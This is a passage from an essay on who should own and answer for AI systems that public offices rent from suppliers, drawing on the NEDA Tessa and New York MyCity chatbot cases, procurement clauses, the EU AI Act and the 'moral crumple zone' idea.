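NEDA would have had a clearer case against Cass if their contract had limited Tessa to replies NEDA had approved. But Cass ran Tessa for NEDA for free, so NEDA had little to bargain with. A small office that rents a model on standard terms also has little bargaining power. Public bodies can strengthen their position by buying together or by starting from a shared text, such as the model clauses for purchasing AI that an EU-backed group of procurement experts updated in March 2025.

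The AI Act should help organisations that build a high-risk system on a supplier's model. Article 25 requires them and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. It doesn't set the price or how long the supplier must keep a version available, so the office would still have to negotiate those terms.

The customer also has to enforce the contract. New York City's technology office paid one contractor $2.5 million for planning and design work on the wider MyCity portal. The contracts required project plans, a roadmap and cost estimates, but the city comptroller found no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. The technology office replied that it had held its contractors accountable.

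A supplier can agree not to replace a model without consent, but no supplier can honestly guarantee that a language model will never write a misleading letter, because suppliers can't predict every answer either. A supplier might instead accept a maximum error rate on an agreed test, or pay compensation when something goes wrong. Compensation gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but the office receives it only after an applicant has received the misleading letter.

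### An owner without access or authority

Critics can object that naming a system owner under these conditions gives an organisation someone to blame without giving it more control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A nearby employee can absorb the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Rystrøm and colleagues use the term when discussing both learned scores and language models.

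The objection holds for many individual employees. Suppose the head of claims is responsible for a rented model but can't see its logs, find out which version is running, refuse an update or end the contract. If the supplier changes the model and it begins to recommend wrongful refusals, the head of claims may first hear of it from an applicant's lawyer. Making the head of claims the owner would not prevent any of these refusals, and it might discourage the director from asking who approved the contract.

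It is less convincing as a defence for the organisation, which chose the supplier and can usually stop using the model. NEDA did so within a day. New York City could have taken its chatbot down without anyone's permission in March 2024, when it had evidence of illegal advice. The city lacked the will to act, and more access to Microsoft's model would not have changed that.

The office can meet the objection by choosing the owner based on who holds the powers. If only the director can cancel the contract, the director should be the owner, or should authorise the head of claims in writing to suspend the model without asking first. The head of claims also needs to receive the supplier's notices directly and have a budget for tests. If the supplier refuses to provide version names or notice of changes, the director should decide whether to sign anyway and record that decision under their own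 name.
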